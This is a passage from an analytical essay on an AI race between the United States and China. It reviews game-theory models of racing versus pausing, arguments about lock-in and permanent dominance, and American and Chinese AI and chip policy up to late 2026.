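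Cutting off trade would be expensive for the leader too. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought imagines that a complete break might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that expected to recover within a few years might accept that loss, or threaten a break to get better terms of trade. An alliance could avoid some of the cost, but its members would have to trust each other, because if 51 equal partners left 49 others behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25.

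Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version of this is a group of democracies extending today's chip controls to more advanced AI. These views are tentative, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. AI researchers are more willing to expect a large speedup. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks.

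A leading country could also stay ahead by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources would have a far larger economy than any country limited to Earth. But if countries could claim these resources only in proportion to their economies, a country would already have to be dominant on Earth to get most of them. Forethought thinks that, in that case, space might only secure the position of a country that was already dominant.

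### Keeping power once a state has it

Even states without serious foreign rivals have eventually lost power. Rulers die and their successors want different things, officials become corrupt or disloyal, and populations revolt. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove these causes of change. An institution run by AI systems could keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer, if it were strong enough to defend itself against everyone else.

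Their argument relies partly on the fact that computers can copy information exactly. Later judges decide what a paper constitution means, whereas an AI that understands a set of goals in detail could be stored, copied and consulted again centuries later, whenever its successors disagreed about what the goals required. Storage can fail, but keeping several copies and going with the majority makes errors very rare. If each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and the institution repairs faulty copies annually, a majority of three copies will be wrong in about 0.03% of years, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million years. Spreading the copies over many places would protect them from natural disasters.

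Finnveden and his co-authors also assume that developers can reliably give AI systems goals and check that later systems share them. If developers can't, a government that tried to lock in its own rule might lock in something it never intended, or lose control altogether. Storing perfect copies of a goal would not correct a mistake in it, so an institution could preserve its instructions faithfully and still make a decision that destroys it.

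The lock-in argument is mostly about how an institution could keep power it already has. It applies to an institution that the world's main economic and military powers set up together, or at least one that no outsider can overthrow. A country with a half-year lead is far from that position. It would first have to use the lead to disarm its rivals, outgrow them or persuade them to join, while they could still copy its technology or attack its data centres. The argument makes a permanent advantage more believable for a state that gets through this period, and so more tempting to pursue, but it does little to show that a state would get through.

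Democracies would also find it hard to keep an advantage permanently, because each new government can change course. A president who wanted to make American dominance permanent would have to stop later presidents and voters from giving it up. Doing so would undermine Aschenbrenner's reason for trusting a democracy with superintelligence, which is that its people can notice and correct their mistakes.

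## What game theory says about racing and pausing

Two governments may race for a lasting lead even if both would prefer that nobody had one, because each fears what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when an agreement to hold back would last despite this fear. Several researchers have modeled an AI race. They mostly agree that a large enough shared danger makes restraint possible, but they disagree about whether one country's caution helps while its rival keeps racing.

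### Two games that look alike

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), describes one of the simplest models of an AGI race. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and speeding up by neglecting safety. One or the other is certain to build it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that speeds up alone is more likely to be first, but if either country speeds up, both face the extra danger.

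To put invented numbers on this, let being first be worth 100 and being second 20, and give a country that speeds up alone an 80% chance of being first. If the danger costs each country 10, the expected results are as follows, with the American result first in each pair:

| | China holds back | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **US speeds up** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

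In this prisoner's dilemma, each country gets a higher payoff by speeding up, whatever the other does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if the other speeds up. So both speed up and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back.

If the danger costs each country 40, the results change:

| | China holds back | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
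| **US speeds up** | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

A country should still speed up if its rival does, since 20 is better than −4. But if its rival holds back, speeding up now gives it 44 instead of 60. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each country wants to hold back as long as it believes the other will.

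More generally, let A be the value of being first and B the value of being second. Let x be the chance that a country is first if it holds back while its rival speeds up, and c the cost of the danger. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if the left side is smaller than c. In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24.

The two games require different agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country gains 14 by cheating, so a treaty needs a penalty larger than that, or inspections that catch a cheat before the cheater benefits. In the trust dilemma, a country that cheats loses 16, so the treaty needs no penalty. But a country that wrongly trusts its rival ends up 24 worse off than if it had raced too. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Inspections would help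 mainly by making each side more confident that the other is holding back.

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty between close rivals make more sense if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues don't settle which game it is, because that depends on how large both governments believe the prize and the danger are.

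### Hostility, numbers and information

Countries can also choose how much caution to give up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Each team also has a random capability between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

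Take n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se, the difference between winning and letting a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

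s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the right side is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. With μ at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
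| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. If μ is 2, so that capability counts for more, two fully hostile teams run no risk of disaster when neither knows its own or its rival's capability. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, even a strong team takes risks if its rival is close behind. At lower levels of enmity, openness can be safer than secrecy, as the table shows.

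Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states and uses a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, after safety is subtracted, wins about 60% of the time if m is 2 and 88% if m is 10. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

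Luck also changes the finding about information. In the main example, a race in which both states know each other's capability is riskier than a secret one if m is above about 6, and safer if m is lower. This matters for the estimates that American and British agencies publish of how far behind Chinese models are. If a lead of half a year would decide everything, telling both sides that they are close could make them more reckless. If it would decide little, the estimates probably help, since they discourage a government from racing against an imaginary lead.

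Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the 1950s as an example of how secrecy can hurt. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build its own. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper's other cases fit less well. It treats South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons, as a country a short way behind a capable leader, although both superpowers had thousands of far more advanced weapons. The paper's four cases illustrate the model but are too few to test it well.

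A race is also more dangerous if the loser's work can cause a disaster. Each state's own caution then protects it less, because its rival's carelessness can still ruin it. If two fully hostile states know nothing about their capabilities, and both affect the danger equally, each chooses as little as half the safety it would if only the winner affected the danger.

### A race that lasts for years

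Governments can change their policies when they see what their rivals are doing, so Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In one version, both start by holding back, and if either speeds up, both race from then on.

This can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the numbers in the first table, a country that cheats gains 24 if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, but it also starts a race that loses it 10 no matter when AGI arrives. If the countries' benefits from AI in the meantime don't depend on the pace they choose, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival reacts is above 10/24, or about 42%. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a country would have to race in secret for six years before cheating became worthwhile. At 30% a year, two years would be enough.

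An agreement not to race is easier to keep while AGI still looks distant and each side can see what the other is doing. Higher profits from racing in the meantime would weaken it. It would also fail if both sides knew which round would be the last. Nobody could punish cheating in that round, so both would race. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start.

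Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about repetition. In his basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. The competition gets worse when he repeats the game, adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, or allows a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to other countries. His basic result also differs from what supporters of MAIM hope for, because the sabotage happens without stopping the competition.

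In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. They suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. AI that stays within the limits of that knowledge is harmless, but once the most advanced AI exceeds them, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. Under what they call pacing, a firm that gets ahead eventually stops and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up, while the firm behind races to close the gap.

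Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and by 5% if they paced, meaning they developed AI no faster than safety research could keep up. Both would then do better by pacing if racing carried more than about a 5% risk of disaster a year. But each also has to expect the other to pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race at low risk. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last, much as in a trust dilemma between countries. Racing stops being stable only at high risk. Faster safety progress helps, but a race is still possible even when safety research almost keeps up with the fastest development.

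Hidden progress makes pacing harder here too, because a firm that can keep a new model to itself for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with the warning from Armstrong and colleagues about information, which concerns knowing how close a rival is. That knowledge can tempt a team to cut corners. But a promise is worth more when each side can see whether the other has kept it. An agreement could require inspectors to check whether a project has paused without revealing how good its models are.

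### When pausing is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, ask when a government would pause work on superintelligence for selfish reasons. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The model has five main variables:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The chance that a state keeps control of its AI if it wins. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. |
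| W | How much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, from 0 to 1 |
| C | The cost of losing control, compared with a safe win worth 1 |
| Δ | The leader's advantage in capability |
| σ | How uncertain the result of the race is |

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a loss of control is worth −C, whichever state causes it. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which roughly 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

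If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost in speed of

B = (1 − s)/σ

Between equal states with σ at 0.2, B is 0.75, which raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to 68%.

To decide whether to race, a state compares the extra wins it would get with the chance of turning a safe win into a catastrophe. Let Q be its rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The state pauses in response to a pause if

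C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

and pauses even while its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

For equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.2, the first threshold is 6.67 × 0.528 × 0.5 − 1, or about 0.76. The second is 5.67 × 1.117 × 0.5 − 1, or about 2.16. The payoffs for three values of C show what happens on either side of them:

| C | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races | What the states do |
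|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Both race |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.17 | They face a trust dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.02 | Both pause |

In the last row, a state prefers to pause even if its rival races, because racing would only make a catastrophe more likely.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If losing is less terrible (W = 0.7), both states race only if C is below about 0.23, and both pause once C is above 1.22. If the race is more predictable (σ = 0.1, with W back at 1), the thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86, because cutting corners improves a state's odds more and only a worse catastrophe makes pausing attractive.

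In Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody always wins the race, and a higher σ only makes it less certain who. σ is the inverse of m, the measure of decisiveness used by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so a σ of 0.2 is the same as an m of 5. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but that uncertainty would also lower the value of racing, which the model leaves out.

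An unequal race can end with only one state pausing. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, with σ at 0.1 and W at 1, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Both race if C is below about 1.35, and both pause if it is above about 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader expects to win anyway, so it has little reason to risk racing. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses.

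A country with a comfortable lead that slows down for safety might avoid causing a disaster itself but make it more likely that a less careful country wins. This complicates the argument that such a country has room to slow down. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, suggests that the danger depends on how hostile the two states are. If they are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

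The leader could also offer the laggard benefits for holding back. In *The IAEA Solution*, also from 2022, Stafford and Trager analyse a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both states would keep such a deal without anyone to enforce it. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China has a similar form.

### What the value of winning does to the result

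The thresholds look complicated, but W and C affect them only through one ratio:

W/(1 + C)

The ratio divides the difference between winning and losing by the difference between winning and catastrophe, so it measures how bad losing is compared with catastrophe. For equal states with σ at 0.2, both race if losing is more than 57% as bad as catastrophe, and both pause if it is less than 32% as bad. Between 32% and 57%, they face a trust dilemma.

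This ratio is the same as enmity (e) in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. Roussel and colleagues present their model as a departure because a catastrophe can do more harm than winning does good, but the older model could represent the same situation with a lower e. The new results come from adding luck and from making states choose between a full race and a complete pause.

A belief in permanent dominance can also start a race by raising this ratio. When future years are valued as before, a two-year lead is worth 1.95 and a permanent one 20. Suppose a government considers catastrophe 10 worse than losing. If it expects the winner's lead to last two years, losing is 1.95/11.95, or 16%, as bad as catastrophe, and the government pauses. If it expects the lead to be permanent, the figure is 20/30, or 67%, and it races. The government could be equally worried about losing control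 and treat AI as a security priority in both cases.

This fairly strongly supports the weaker version of the claim, that the priority leads to a bid for dominance only together with other beliefs. It also suggests that governments could make a race less likely by making defeat less frightening. Better defences, a secure nuclear deterrent or a credible promise to share the benefits would all reduce W.

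### Whether one side's restraint reduces the danger

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues and the model by Roussel and colleagues lead to different advice for a country whose rival is already racing. In the RAND model, both countries face the full danger if either speeds up. Holding back alone doesn't reduce that danger, so the country should always race too, however severe it is. In the Roussel model, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. A cautious country might still win, and the world would then be safe, so pausing alone is worthwhile if the danger is severe enough.

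Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that states may deploy AI even when they expect it to do more harm than good. If a catastrophe would hurt both states equally whoever caused it, the harm cancels out when a state compares moving first with letting its rival do so. Tan calls the conditions under which states deploy anyway the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Tan doesn't expect smaller disasters to stop the race either, because states would still want the prize for being first. States could shrink the region by sharing the prize or by making whoever deploys unsafe AI bear more of the harm.

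Tan's reasoning is strongest when a rival will go ahead regardless. If one state's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, the catastrophe is no longer equally likely whether a state races or holds back, so its harm doesn't cancel out when the two choices are compared. It therefore matters a great deal whether each government thinks it can influence the other. In Tan's model, officials who are sure China will never slow down have a reason to race, however dangerous they think AI is.

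Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds an effect between these extremes for competing companies. His model follows three companies from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule limiting the share of computing power that all three spend on making AI more capable would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down partly, and the danger falls by much less.

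Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race. The model therefore can't show that companies will race or that the danger is this high, but it helps explain why they might go so fast. Each company gets the whole benefit of arriving early and counts only its own third of the shared loss. In Gan's main case, competition for the prize matters more than ignoring others' losses.

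Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Countries are unlikely to do this with technology they consider vital to their security. Gan also points out that real publication is slower and less complete than in the model.

### What counts as a pause

Roussel and colleagues call their cautious option a moratorium, but after both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, though safely. The same is true of AGI in the RAND model. Each state therefore still has reason to fear coming second, even when both hold back. Under a real ban neither state would win, so their incentives would be different.

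Let G be how much better it is to win than to live in a world where nobody builds superintelligence. Let D be how much worse a catastrophe is than that world, and q the chance that building superintelligence causes one. If its rival respects the ban, a state gains by breaking it only if (1 − q)G is greater than qD, which means that

q < G/(G + D)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the state gains by breaking the ban whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 50%. This threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the state has no reason to cheat on a rival that keeps the ban.

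This formula doesn't include how much the state would hate to lose, because a rival that respects the ban can't win. Fear of losing still matters if the state suspects its rival of cheating, so the two could fail to agree even though neither wanted to break the ban. In that case, they would need better inspections more than heavier punishments.

People who agree about the chance of catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether a ban would hold. Someone who says it would hold only if catastrophe were more likely than not is assuming that winning is as good as catastrophe is bad. Most people would probably reject that assumption if catastrophe meant extinction. A leader might accept it, for example if he hoped superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save him.

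### What two players and one choice leave out

In the Roussel model, a state can only pause completely or race and accept a 15% risk. If two equal states both pause, with W and C at 1 and σ at 0.2, each gets 0.50. A state that races alone gets about 0.48, so neither gains by racing. But if a state could cut its precautions just enough to run a 1% risk, it would get slightly more than 0.50. Its rival might then do the same, and the two could gradually end up in the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. A treaty would therefore need monitoring that detects small violations as well as open racing.

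Treating a race as a single choice also leaves out its stages. A government might safely pause today but find it much harder a month before a breakthrough, when more safety work would reduce the danger only slightly and its rival could be about to win. Roussel and colleagues expect that including these stages would change when pausing makes sense. Abraham and colleagues partly address the problem with repeated games, but they keep the chance of AGI arriving the same in every round. If that chance rose over time, a promise that held in the early rounds might fail later.

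Many more than two groups are trying to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Few of them could compete with the leading American and Chinese companies. But if the leaders paused for years while chips got cheaper, others might catch up. Armstrong and colleagues generally find that adding teams increases the danger, and so does Gan. A lasting agreement between the United States and China would probably have to include other countries or be able to restrain them.

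In most of these models, the game ends when one state wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, perhaps an unsafe one. If the winner couldn't prevent this, racing would be less attractive, because winning would be worth less and the danger would last longer. But the winner would also have a strong reason to stop everyone else from continuing, and so to try to make its temporary lead permanent.

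Governments act on what they believe the cost C to be, which may differ from its true value. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising. They point to the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and to the 28 countries that recognised catastrophic risks from AI in the Bletchley Declaration later that year. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They cite polls as well, but these are of Americans and are little help in judging what Chinese leaders believe.

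An agreement can last only if both governments see the danger. Suppose that in an equal race, with W at 1 and σ at 0.2, the United States puts C at 1.5 and China puts it at 0.5. The United States would pause if China did, but China races whatever the United States does, so the United States races too. If China's estimate rose to 1.5, both could pause. A government that believes superintelligence is dangerous therefore has a selfish reason to share its evidence with its rival.

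## What the United States and China have said and done

If a belief in permanent dominance can start a race, it matters whether governments hold that belief. Their decisions are better evidence than their speeches, because a president who wants a modest lead still has reasons to promise a great one. A government that wanted a lead would fund research, build data centres and limit what it sold to its rival. To make its advantage permanent, it would also have to keep its best technology from friendly countries, restrain rival projects indefinitely and probably take control of any work on superintelligence.

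### How American officials describe the goal

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer take a "sliding scale" approach of staying just a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in the most important technologies. In advanced chips, he said, the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan spoke of leading rather than dominating, but he didn't say how large a lead would be enough.

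Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, from October 2024, called on the United States to "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", told agencies to adopt AI faster and supported international rules. A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but can't make policy, went much further. Rendall and colleagues quote its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission asked for a programme to get AGI first, but it didn't ask for a way to stop others from ever getting it.

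Under President Trump, the usual word became "dominance". His AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In a statement at the front, Trump calls for the country to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Taken literally, this is close to a permanent advantage. The plan's measures are more ordinary, such as faster permits for data centres and more exports. It also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which Chinese companies can download and study.

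Trump uses "dominance" so freely that we can infer little from the word. He has also created a National Energy Dominance Council and signed an order on "drone dominance". In a June 2026 fact sheet, the White House used the heading "Driving American AI Dominance" for a list that included his ban on ideologically biased AI in federal agencies, a policy that could not disarm China.

The military's plans are a better test of whether the United States is seeking a permanent advantage. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force, with projects such as drone swarms and access to the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The military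 therefore expected to get its best AI up to a month after the public did, so it wasn't planning around a secret superintelligence. According to The Cipher Brief, the budget also didn't match the strategy's ambitions.

By June 2026, Trump was appealing to American leadership in AI to introduce more oversight. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he credited the American lead partly to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted the order and a national security memorandum from the same week as a turn towards caution.

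Other officials talked mainly about the danger of losing. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Senator Jim Banks called the contest a "moral race". Both gave defensive reasons to compete and did not call for permanent dominance.

Trump's September 2026 order on the term "Super Intelligence" renamed the technology without changing its legal meaning. That week the leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In October, Trump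 chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Trump had just promised to name someone to oversee the accord, so the force may have that much smaller job rather than running the crash programme its name suggests. The accord leaves the most powerful models with private companies, which are to supervise themselves.

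### What Washington has done about chips

Sullivan's distinction between a sliding scale and the largest possible lead matters a great deal because it can determine whether the gap in chips keeps growing. Suppose chips double in performance every two years. If the United States never lets China buy anything better than today's chips, the best American chips will be 8 times as powerful as China's imports after six years and 32 times as powerful after ten. If it lets China buy any chip that is at least three years old, the gap will stay at about 2.8 times, however long the policy lasts.

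The export controls that the Commerce Department introduced in October 2022 set fixed technical limits, which it didn't raise as chips improved. Nothing else the United States has done openly about AI has come as close to what a permanent advantage would require. But Biden's officials didn't seem to think they could hold China back forever. In December 2024, his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told the Wall Street Journal that trying to do so was "a fool's errand" and that American investment mattered more.

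Trump moved back towards the sliding scale. In December 2025, he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the best Nvidia chip China could previously buy legally. The Commerce Department then cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy the H200. In November 2026, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

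Trump explained the sales by saying that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had earlier said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". If this worked, it could give the United States influence that lasted longer than its lead in models, because a country that depended on American chips would have to keep buying them. But announcing the plan on television gave Beijing a good reason to avoid dependence. Commercial interest is the simpler explanation for the sales, given the government's share of the revenue and Nvidia's long campaign for permission to sell.

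American policy towards other countries also fits poorly with seeking a permanent advantage. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the world, including friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. Trump's Commerce Department dropped it in May, before companies had to comply, and the administration backed huge data centre projects in the Gulf. In September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told senators that the US should defend its lead by exporting complete packages of chips, algorithms and applications, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025). Trump had already ordered a programme to promote such exports, described in HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. In Forethought's argument about outgrowing the world, the leader has to do nearly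 the opposite and stop its technology from spreading even to its friends.

The United States tightened its policy again on November 16, 2026, when the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. HeadTopics reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Four days later, Trump said he would penalise companies that built data centres abroad. If he did, more of the world's computing power would stay in the United States. But he was also defending data centre construction at home, which voters from both parties had opposed in the midterm elections, so his statement may have had little to do with China.

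WGCU describes Lutnick as a supporter of chip sales and Bessent as more hawkish, and Trump has acknowledged both views. The administration could still pursue a permanent advantage, but officials who favor one would have to win the argument over chip sales again every few months.

### The programme that nobody has announced

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest thing to the Manhattan Project the commission proposed. His order called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It gives researchers AI tools built on the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data. These tools could speed up a lot of science, including some with military uses, but the mission isn't a project to build AGI.

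The US government has also penalized one of the country's leading AI developers. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier AI on classified American networks. The Cipher Brief reports that it then refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk, a label previously kept for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. A government that expected a few months to decide who dominates the world would be foolish to alienate such a company, but one that wanted complete control over AI might punish any supplier that set limits. The dispute is much stronger evidence that officials want obedience than that they want a permanent advantage over China.

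Trump's missile shield is stronger evidence that the United States is seeking a permanent advantage. In January 2025, he ordered a system, later named Golden Dome, to defend the country against "any foreign aerial attack", with some of its interceptors in space. China and Russia jointly condemned it that May as "deeply destabilizing". A working shield would remove the main obstacle to using an AI lead for coercion. But Americans have wanted one since the 1980s, long before anyone in government worried about superintelligence, and Trump didn't present it as part of his AI policy. Chinese planners might still feel threatened by it, whatever the motive.

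The largest known data centres belong to companies. A secret government programme could exist, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that a government could keep a superintelligence project hidden.

### Whether China is racing

China also treats AI as a security matter. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, in the usual English translation. The Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", which would make the goal less ambitious. The American intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment, as summarised by The Cipher Brief, concluded that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. Even on that reading, the plan's goal is to take the lead, and it contains nothing about preventing other countries from ever regaining it.

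China's more recent plans focus on using AI widely. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This focus is close to what Jeffrey Ding would recommend, and it suggests that the government does not expect a single breakthrough to be decisive.

By mid-2026, Nvidia hadn't delivered any of the H200 chips that the Commerce Department had cleared for China, because Beijing was quietly steering its big technology companies away from them to protect Chinese chipmakers. In November, Bessent still saw a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Turning down the chips makes sense if Chinese leaders expect a long competition in which having their own supply matters more. If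 they believed that superintelligence was two years away and would decide who ruled the world, they should have bought every chip they could get. They might also have feared that the chips contained hidden ways for the United States to disable them.

Several Chinese companies talk about superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company aims to build AGI. Wu was speaking at a conference where Alibaba sells cloud computing, so he had much the same commercial reasons to make large promises as an American executive would. But he probably also meant it, since Alibaba is spending tens of billions of dollars on AI.

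There are official signs of interest too. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that the Chinese state was supporting a different route to AGI, through AI that learns from the physical and social world. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Treating researchers as strategic assets shows that the government thinks AI matters, though it might do the same to protect an ordinary industry.

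The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to use AI on the battlefield. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the PLA hopes to make decisions faster than its opponents, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Cipher Brief reports that China is deploying autonomous drones quickly and working swarms into its military doctrine. The PLA also plans to use DeepSeek, although the example given is military healthcare. These uses of AI could all help China win a war over Taiwan, and none of them requires superintelligence.

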